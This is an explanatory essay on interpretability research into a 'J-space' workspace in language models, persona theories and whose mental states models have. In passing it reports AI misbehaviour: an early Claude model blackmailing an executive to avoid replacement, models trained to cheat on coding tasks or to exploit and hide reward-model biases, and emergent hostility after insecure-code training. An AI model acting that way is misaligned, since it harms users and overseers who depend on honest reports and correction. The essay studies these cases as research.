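This isn't surprising, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on what the model says. They needed to test whether other representations of rugby would work as well. To get a fuller representation of a concept, they asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new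 item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest and 88% for swapping the J-lens vectors themselves.

The researchers scaled both components to the same length before comparing them. A component with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so this enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the rest. The result shows that a change of a given size affects reports far more when it is made inside the J-space than outside it, but not that the small component affects reports more than the rest does at its natural size.

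The researchers also swapped the non-J-space component while holding the relevant J-space values fixed at every position and layer. The effect of the swap fell from 5% to zero, so the non-J-space component had apparently influenced the answer only by changing the J-space later on.

They also tested whether the model could report something it was not about to say. They told it that they might have injected a "thought" into its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model named lightning as the thought but didn't write the word elsewhere in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

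This is better evidence about what the model names than about whether it can detect an injection. In one test, the researchers injected nothing but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's top guess for the thought was "elephant", which was already in the J-space while the model processed the question. So the model reads its answer from the J-space, but it may not be able to tell an injected word from one that was already there.

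Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows the limits of a model's reports about its own computation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people often invent explanations for their own choices. A model could correctly report an intermediate result in its J-space and still be wrong about how it computed that result.

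### Holding a thought in mind

The second test was directed modulation, changing the contents of the J-space on instruction. The researchers asked the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" at a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then, at later layers, to "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

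The target words almost never appeared when the prompt contained no such instruction. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction. This looks like control, though some of the effect is probably a response to the word itself, since the researchers found that mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

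In a cleaner version of the experiment, the prompt doesn't name the concept. The researchers showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never entered the J-space. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases, so the question changed only whether the word "adjective" became available in the J-space.

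### Reasoning with unspoken steps

In the third test, of internal reasoning, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6". The swap could change the answer directly, without any second step, if the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate word or the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number.

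They also split the representation of the intermediate into its J-space component and the rest, as they had for reports. This time they built the representation by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken word in different ways, without using the J-lens. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component produced the new answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the rest produced the new answer in only 6% of trials. The J-space component held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, so a probe could detect "spider" very accurately while reading mostly from activations that contribute little to this kind of reasoning.

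Two other examples involve longer or more abstract steps. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5's readout showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. In another prompt, the model had chosen A in a game, learned that the outcome made it either happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the choice, answering with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both directions. Nanda found this especially convincing because he could see no good reason for "switch" to be represented at a full stop unless the model was going to use it to choose the letter.

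### One concept, many uses

A workspace should make the same content available for many purposes. The researchers tested this fourth property, flexible generalisation, by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed the answers to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". One would expect this if the network had a single variable for the country that several rules used.

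The swap often failed in the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Random guessing would score far lower, because the model can output any token. But a high-level account whose variables behave as predicted in 40% of swaps leaves a lot unexplained.

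Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Countries worked best, and number words worked badly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "three" may not line up with the vector for the word "three". In the second case, the workspace account would be right and the J-lens would be a poor tool for testing it.

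The network's weights provide some separate evidence. In the middle layers, the feed-forward networks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately between positions. Switching those heads off cut the rate at which the model named an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't lower the rate. In ordinary text, however, switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

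### Spanish for writing, French for reporting

The last property is selectivity. Some tasks should depend on the J-space, and others should work without it. The clearest demonstration uses a passage written in Spanish that never mentions the language. The researchers gave the model several tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
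|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when one sentence is French | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed on nearly every trial, while the last two hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks.

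After the swap, the question "Does the model represent the language as Spanish?" needs two answers. The model still uses the information that the passage is in Spanish to choose the next words, so for writing the answer is yes. When it names the language or an author, it uses a representation of French, so for reporting the answer is no. Either answer alone would lead to a wrong prediction, either that the model will name García Márquez as the author (if yes) or that it will start writing in French (if no). Before the swap, both answers were yes, so nobody would have noticed the difference.

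The swap didn't alter the passage itself, so the model could still have identified the language from the earlier tokens while continuing it. A second experiment intervened at every position, using the character count that models keep to place line breaks. When the model continued a text, numbers were absent from its J-space, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from F to S.

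In the first case the word was in the J-space but the writing didn't depend on it, and in the second the count entered the J-space only when a question required it. Both are problems for someone who checks a readout. When the sales assistant writes about the car, the seller's notes may affect its choice of words even if "accident" is missing from the readout, and "accident" may also appear there without affecting the reply.

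### Removing the J-space

To test selectivity more broadly, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that they wouldn't just block the answer. They varied the range of layers and called ablation over the widest range "heavy ablation".

Heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, or find an answer in a given text. Scores for summaries, analogies, translation and sonnets fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

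Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a model that "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". However, the model also got worse at open-ended trivia questions, although recalling a fact sounds routine, and did not get worse at many multiple-choice questions that people find hard. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need it. That definition would make "automatic tasks bypass the J-space" true whatever the experiments find. The claim can be tested only if someone classifies the tasks beforehand, as the researchers did in the Spanish experiment.

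### How close it comes to a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, see many parallels in these results. They also proposed new tests while the research was under way.

One experiment looked for something like ignition in the brain, where a barely visible stimulus either enters the workspace fully or fades, so brain activity doesn't rise in proportion to the stimulus's strength. The Anthropic researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, they settled near one country or the other, and a small change in the mixture could switch them between the two. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so it is some independent evidence that a change takes place at that depth.

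In another test, the model read a passage that implied a country, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the early workspace layers left the model able to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name another country. The early representation seems to help the model avoid a word, while a later one helps it say the word.

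Capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory, because several vectors can belong to one idea. Twenty-five active vectors is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. After a few words of a list of 80 animals, the J-space contained nearly all 80, including those the model hadn't reached. With lists of unrelated words, it held about six of the words read so far, counting all layers together, and only one or two at any single layer.

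The biggest difference between the brain and the model is recurrence. Signals in the brain circulate between regions, so content can return to the processors that produced it and stay active. A forward pass has no such loop. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the model's depth may partly take the place of time, and that the model closes a loop whenever it writes a token and reads it back, though a single token carries little of what was in the J-space.

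Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible moral status of AI, distinguish three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms control which representations enter and what effects they have. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense, with a bottleneck and separate modules that all receive its contents.

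Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for a privileged set strong. They see signs of a stream, such as the attention heads that copy J-lens vectors, but aren't convinced there is one. They mainly worry that the J-lens selects vectors for their influence on later output. One representation might be influential because it is useful for arithmetic and another because it is useful for stories, with no common mechanism behind them. The J-lens would find both, and the vectors it found would look widely connected on average. The J-lens researchers themselves say they haven't shown separate modules, which is a problem for describing the model as a full workspace, because "the workspace broadcasts to all modules" has no clear meaning in a network without modules.

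Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from the workspace it may approximate. A real workspace could have a single representation for dogs, even though the vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG". It could also represent sheepdogs, a concept that may take several tokens to write, or a dog as the one performing an action. The J-lens can find only concepts that match a single token, a limitation the Anthropic researchers also stress. The concepts it can find therefore depend partly on how developers built the tokenizer.

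### Replication on an open model

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to repeat several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He considers the core claims replicated, but the results varied:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing reports by swapping | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Division into groups of layers | Similar, but less clean |
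| Shared concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic steps | Failed |

The result for two-step questions revives the objection about "spider" and "8". Suppose that the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for "capital city", and that Beijing is related to China in the same way. In a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the stream might contain

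France + capital ≈ Paris

Swapping France for China then gives

China + capital ≈ Beijing

The answer changes even though the network never used France to look up Paris. The timing of the swaps counts against this explanation for Claude. Nanda thinks it may be correct for Qwen on the questions his team used, which were probably too easy. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes by his team or from using a weaker model. Those explanations are plausible but untested, so for now the evidence for multi-step reasoning in the J-space comes mainly from Claude.

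Nanda's team also reported a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be either prose or verse. When the team pushed the activations away from them, Qwen became less likely to recognise a pun. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls these results preliminary, and the team hand-picked the prompts. If the results hold up, the J-space can contain a word for what the model is about to do as well as for what it is processing. The J-lens could miss the same state in a model whose vocabulary has no single token for it.

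Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives imperfect access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour and then test them with other methods.

### Training what the model would say

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The Anthropic researchers tested this with counterfactual reflection training:

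1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Haiku 4.5 start on them, and stopped each attempt at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
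4. They removed the principles from the examples and trained Haiku only on the reflections.

The training never rewarded better behaviour on the tasks themselves, but Haiku behaved measurably better on them afterwards when nobody interrupted it with a question. Words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in its J-space, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

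The improvement alone is weak evidence for a workspace, since training on thousands of texts about honesty might improve behaviour for many reasons. Nanda makes a similar point. Removing the directions is more informative, because it suggests the improvement depended on representations of those words. A useful comparison would be to remove the same directions from a model that had learned to behave better in some other way. If its behaviour got equally worse, the directions would simply be important for honest behaviour in general.

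### Words for deception

The engineer with the used-car reply could run the J-lens on the end of the customer's question and look for words such as "fake" or "hidden". The Anthropic researchers did much the same with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and started each reply with "I". At that word, the J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The J-space of a comparison model without this training contained essentially none of these words.

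However, many of these words had already appeared earlier in training, when the model had only learned from documents describing ways to cheat and had not yet practised any. The words may therefore have reflected the subject of the documents as much as an intention to cheat. The researchers also warn that well-practised misbehaviour could run automatically, in which case the J-lens might show nothing.

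In another test, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 search results about Anthropic that were fabricated to mislead it, and the readout again included "fake" and "fraud". The words fit the search results in that test, but in the coding model they seem to fit the model's own reply. If the engineer finds "fraud" in the readout at the end of the customer's question, the assistant may be about to commit fraud, or it may have noticed that the seller is committing it.

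## Whose states they are: the network, the character or the text

A signal for deception can mean that the assistant is writing fiction, has noticed someone else's lie, or is lying itself. Suppose the engineer has a well-tested direction for deception, and it is active in three chats. In the first, a user asks for a scene in which a car dealer cheats a widow, and the model writes the dealer's lines. In the second, a seller tells the assistant that his car has never been in an accident, but the repair bill he pasted in shows that it has. In the third, the assistant tells a customer that a damaged car has never been in an accident. Most people would say the model is deceiving someone only in the third chat.

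The direction is active in all three, so anything that sets the third chat apart must be elsewhere in the network:

| | Dealer in a story | Seller's lie | Assistant's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the false claim | A fictional character | The user | The assistant, in its own voice |
| Who is supposed to believe it | The widow | The assistant | The customer |
| What the direction helps to produce | The dealer's lines | The assistant's suspicion | The false reply |
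| Likely effect of removing it | A more honest dealer | A more trusting assistant | An honest reply |

"The model is deceiving" can mean that the network represents the claim as false, treats it as a sincere statement by the current speaker, represents the customer as someone who may believe it, and uses all this to choose the reply. In that sense, the description is true only of the third chat. Even then, the deceiver could be the network itself or only the assistant character.

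### The speaker and the other speaker

Research on emotions gives some idea of how a model distinguishes between speakers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt it, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions.

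The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active in later layers when the stated dose is 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, than when it is a safe 1,000 mg. The user isn't terrified, so the vector seems to reflect an assessment of the situation.

To find out whose emotions the model represents, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They then made four sets of vectors, for the person's and the assistant's emotions during the person's and the assistant's turns. The vectors for the assistant's emotions while the assistant spoke were very similar to those for the person's emotions while the person spoke. A second group of vectors, almost perpendicular to the first, represented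 the emotions of whoever wasn't speaking. This suggests that the network has no special vectors for the assistant's emotions, since those should have been similar in both kinds of turn. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the two speakers with generic characters.

Deception may not work the same way, but if it does, the engineer could tell the second chat from the third. A vector for "the current speaker is deceiving" would be active during the seller's message in the second chat and during the assistant's reply in the third. It might not distinguish the story from the assistant's lie, because both false claims occur in the assistant's turn.

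The emotion vectors also affect what the assistant does. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities started with equal scores, the model would pick the one with the added vector about 77% of the time for "blissful" and 15% for "hostile".

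In another test, an assistant called Alex learns from company emails that a new system will replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The researchers didn't use the final version because it recognised such scenarios as tests too often. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate of blackmail, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The researchers had made these vectors from stories about other characters, so the network seems to use the same states to produce those characters' behaviour and the assistant's.

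People can remain desperate while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting state in a language model, using a classifier for 15 emotions trained partly on dialogues where speakers hid their feelings or discussed a neutral topic. It identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents it responded weakly, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They found no good evidence of an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation, though attention may recover a speaker's emotion from earlier positions when it is needed.

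### Simulators, role play and layers

If the assistant is one of many characters the network can produce, we would expect the network to reuse the same states for different speakers. The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in 2022, in an account of language models as simulators. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the simulator as an engine that can produce a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt. These characters are called simulacra. On this account, the dealer in the story wants the widow's money in the sense that characters in novels want things, and the network wants nothing. If the account is right, a new context can replace one set of wishes with another. A preference that influenced the text regardless of who was speaking would be evidence against it.

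In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in terms of role play. Their account is close to janus's, but it is mainly about how to use mental words. "The assistant wants to help" describes the role the model is playing, so the wish belongs to the role. *Simulators* is a theory of what the network does, while the role-play account is compatible with more views about what is playing the role. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) says the model is "not responding on its own behalf". Its developers made their assistant confident, insecure, kindly or arrogant with small changes to the prompt, as one would expect of a role. This way of speaking would be less useful if no prompt could change the assistant's values, or if the assistant pursued aims that fit none of its roles.

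Another account, based on long conversations with Claude, distinguishes three layers:

- The surface consists of near-reflexes, such as stiff, cautious wording when a sensitive topic comes up.
- The character is a stable pattern of values and habits that makes some responses much more likely than others.
- The predictive ground models the whole conversation, including the user. It supplies knowledge and abilities but doesn't care about anything in the way the character does.

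Here, too, values belong to the character, but awareness could exist at more than one layer. The character might treat an evaluation as a real situation while the ground uses signs of a test to predict the text. Whether "the model" knows that it is being tested may therefore depend on which layer is meant.

The account predicts conflicts between layers. The character may correct a reflex, and a prompt with many invented examples of an assistant granting harmful requests may override the character. But the idea came from conversations, and it doesn't specify which activations make up each layer. If changes to the character always altered the reflexes and predictions by the same amount, there would be little reason to distinguish three layers.

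### Choosing an assistant through training

Post-training makes one character much more common than the others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a more precise account of how this happens. It makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a range of possible characters, or personas, some more probable than others.
2. Each post-training example serves as evidence about the assistant. Personas that would have given the trained response become more probable.
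3. The result is still a range, so chance and the prompt affect which version of the assistant appears.
4. What this assistant would do is a key factor in what the AI system does.

The second claim resembles Bayes' rule:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(response | request, persona) × P(persona)

For example, suppose the assistant is helpful with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. A helpful assistant puts an unrequested security flaw into 1% of its programs, and a malicious one into half of them. One training example with such a flaw raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for a flawed program, perhaps to teach a class, both assistants would probably have written one, and the probability of malice would have stayed near 1%.

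Experiments follow this pattern. When researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began expressing hostility to humans when answering unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers. Marks and colleagues don't claim that training follows Bayes' rule exactly, and they think the strictest version of that view goes too far.

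On Marks and colleagues' account, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, but it is more doubtful whether the network has them. Behaviour that no plausible character would show is evidence against the account, and there seem to be some cases of it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, replied that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every strange reply can count as a bad performance, behaviour alone can't refute the account, so what happens inside the network is a better test.

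### Directions for personas

If training selects from personas that the network already has, researchers should be able to find traces of them in the activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues prompted models to show a trait and to suppress it, and called the difference in activations a persona vector. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Adding a vector to the activations increased the trait, and the activations' movement along it during fine-tuning predicted how the model's personality would change.

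Wang and colleagues found a similar "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o models with emergent misalignment. Steering with it increased or reduced the misaligned behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This supports persona selection, because the training seems to have strengthened a feature that the network already used for such characters. A signal that an engineer uses to detect malice may therefore be as strong for a villain's lines as for a malicious assistant's reply.

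Beckmann and Butlin explain how narrow training could have such a broad effect. Fine-tuning can add a constant vector b to the residual stream in every forward pass. If v is the direction for evil and

b = αv

then the training has the same effect as permanent steering along v. This is one possible route, and it doesn't show that every case of emergent misalignment works this way.

For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers prompted three open models to answer questions in 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles such as ghost and demon to roles such as teacher and librarian, with the assistant near the teacher and librarian end. The same dimension existed before post-training, which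 again suggests that post-training selected a region of an existing space.

A model's position can shift during a conversation. To study this drift, the researchers wrote profiles of 20 users, five for each of four kinds of conversation, and generated 20 topics for each user. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations, for example, could move a model away from the assistant's region and make it behave less like an assistant.

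This could help the engineer if a model moves away from the assistant's region to write the dealer's lines. But an assistant can write a villain while remaining the story's author, so the movement may be small. And a malicious assistant could be far from the usual region even if the user hasn't asked it to play a part.

Two 2026 studies that Beckmann and Butlin discuss suggest it would be difficult to find out what the network itself believes or wants, apart from the personas it plays. Gilg and colleagues found a direction for how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email, but for an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth also depended on the persona. If a model is playing someone who sincerely believes that the Earth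 is flat, a probe for this direction may therefore classify "the Earth is flat" as true. The network must still have information about the Earth's real shape to play other characters, but the probe wouldn't identify that information as the network's own opinion.

### What post-training changes

So far, the assistant looks like an unusually common character with no special machinery. But developers mostly train a chat model on the assistant's replies, so the network no longer has to predict the user's next words well. It could instead use its computation on the user's message to prepare the assistant's reply.

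*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on almost the same Tylenol prompt. The researchers looked at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", before the user had asked for anything. When the dose was 8,000 mg, the J-space of the post-trained model contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When it was 1,000 mg, the J-space contained "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels" at both doses.

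They also wrote nine prompts in which a user mentions a death while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies. In the post-trained model, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher while it was still processing the user's message. Nine prompts is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in several other kinds of prompt.

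This is consistent with the emotion study. The network can use the same direction for anyone's grief, while post-training makes it respond to the user's message from the assistant's point of view. A warning during the seller's message in the second chat may therefore be the assistant's reaction to the lie, even though the seller wrote the words at that position.

In another experiment, researchers told the model to play one of 40 characters. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the J-space just before the reply, though they rarely or never appeared in the conversation. They didn't rank highly when the model was playing Claude, or in the base model. This is the most promising sign so far for distinguishing the dealer in the story from an assistant that lies. But in a second experiment, the words also appeared in the J-space during 12 long conversations in which the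 assistant had gradually drifted from its usual character without being assigned a role. They may mean "this is unlike Claude", which would also be true of a real lie to a customer.

The second experiment used questions without an accepted answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The researchers started the model's reply with the option it had rejected. The J-space then contained "BUT", even though the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When they started the reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, the model usually corrected it or stopped. "BUT" was much weaker after factual errors and after choices that didn't fit another person's views. This suggests that the model treats the assistant's own preferences differently from facts or other people's views.

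A lasting goal can also leave traces in unrelated conversations. Researchers trained one model to exploit biases in the automatic scoring of its replies and to conceal this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when a user asked what 17 times 23 is, but never in that of a comparison model. The words recurred in chats with no shared text, so a role in one story wouldn't explain them. They fit a goal of the trained assistant, or of the network that produces it.

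### Preferences and deception outside the assistant

Marks and colleagues describe several views about whether anything besides the assistant has goals. At one extreme is what researchers call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster, in which the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals. Two views fall between these. In one, a router chooses between personas in a way that serves some end. In the other, a second persona plays the assistant, as an actor would, and may distort the part.

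One experiment tests whether the assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. A user's message says that if a coin lands heads, the assistant will get a task that Sonnet 4.5 likes, and if it lands tails, a harmful one. The message breaks off just before the result, so the network has to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variations, it usually gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model gave each outcome about 50%.

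This is evidence against the view that a post-trained network only simulates whoever is speaking. It doesn't establish that the network has wishes of its own, because training may have increased the assistant's traits in every character, or taught the network to expect stories in which things go the assistant's way. Other behaviour counts against a strong shoggoth view. When given only "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file and showed no sign of pursuing a goal outside chats.

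The router makes it possible for a network to deceive users without any persona lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those games. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere and Alice never gives one, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system can do.

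Similarly, the sales network could learn to answer questions about accidents as a salesperson who hasn't read the seller's notes. A direction for a speaker's intention to deceive might then be inactive throughout. The engineer would have to look for the switch to this uninformed character, for instance by checking whether information about the accident is present before the customer's question but stops influencing the reply afterwards. If the switch happens only when the car has been in an accident, the network as a whole is using information about the accident to hide it from the customer. Someone could reasonably call this deception by the system, but the word would no longer describe any character's state of mind.

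### What continues from one message to the next

Suppose the assistant makes the false claim about the car in its first message and defends it ten messages later. To decide whether the same deceiver did both, we need to know what counts as the same subject. Beckmann and Butlin compare four candidates from earlier work and add two based on personas:

| Candidate | What counts as one subject | If a different model takes over | If a prompt brings out an evil persona |
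|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights, wherever they run | New subject | Same subject |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | New subject | Same subject |
| Virtual instance | The model's processing of one conversation, on any hardware | New subject | Same subject |
| Thread | All the virtual instances that continue one conversation | Same subject | Same subject |
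| Instance-persona | One persona within a virtual instance | New subject | New subject |
| Model-persona | One persona of a model, across conversations | New subject | New subject |

The weights persist, but they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware is a poor candidate for what has the states, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many users' conversations at once.

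David Chalmers prefers to assign these states to the conversation thread. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes what users talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense as that of something with the belief, whether or not the belief is real. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this account focuses on the mechanics of conversations and avoids the more interesting question of experience. But that focus is also an advantage for an engineer who wants to predict what the assistant will do and cannot measure experience.

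Jonathan Birch thinks successive forward passes have little in common besides the transcript and the weights, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 connections from the previous 100 positions to the next (8 heads in each of 80 layers for each position), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these connections carry states that resemble beliefs or intentions, such as the plan to use "rabbit" as a rhyme.

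These numbers show how much later steps reuse from earlier ones, but the software can still recompute all of it from the transcript and the weights. Counting connections can't settle whether such reuse is enough for a single mind to persist, because that is a question about minds.

Their argument is stronger when the model changes. A new model can't use the old one's keys and values, so it processes the transcript again with its own weights. If the change comes after "His hunger", the new model may plan to end the line with "habit" where the old one had planned "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin think such a conversation contains two successive minds, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

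The same could happen with a lie. The first model tells the customer that the car is undamaged, although it represents the claim as false. A second model takes over, overlooks the seller's notes, and repeats the claim because it is already in the conversation. On the thread view, one interlocutor made the claim and stood by it, whereas on the virtual instance view, the first subject lied and the second made a mistake. The engineer can run the same tests on both models without choosing a view, but the virtual instance view better predicts which model would correct the claim if reminded of the notes.

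Personas matter when the behaviour changes but the model doesn't. If a user's prompt turns a helpful assistant into an evil one halfway through a chat, the assistant's earlier preferences are a poor guide to what it will do next, so it makes sense to track the persona when predicting behaviour. But a company deciding which product to withdraw needs to track the weights. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that there may be no single correct answer for all purposes.

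### Explanations without a subject

Sceptics can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that any subject has the states. They can agree that adding the "desperate" vector makes the output more likely to contain a threat without supposing that anyone is desperate. The most developed version of this reply treats language models as cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses. A library can contain a lie without itself lying, and a model's false sentence about a car could similarly get its meaning from the people whose texts the network learned from.

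Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view up to a point, but they think it is harder to defend when models refer to new things. Suppose a model makes up a nickname for the damaged car and uses it for the rest of the chat. No earlier author used the nickname for that car, so it is hard to see whose intentions gave it that meaning. Someone could credit the user, who goes along with the name, but that is less convincing if the model uses it in notes that no person reads.

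Other sceptics reject more of the ordinary view. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that these models can't have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires, though people can still gain knowledge from their outputs. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as make-believe and connects it with how people learn from scientific instruments. On this view, a customer who says "the assistant lied to me" is speaking within the make-believe, but the reply can still mislead him about a real car.

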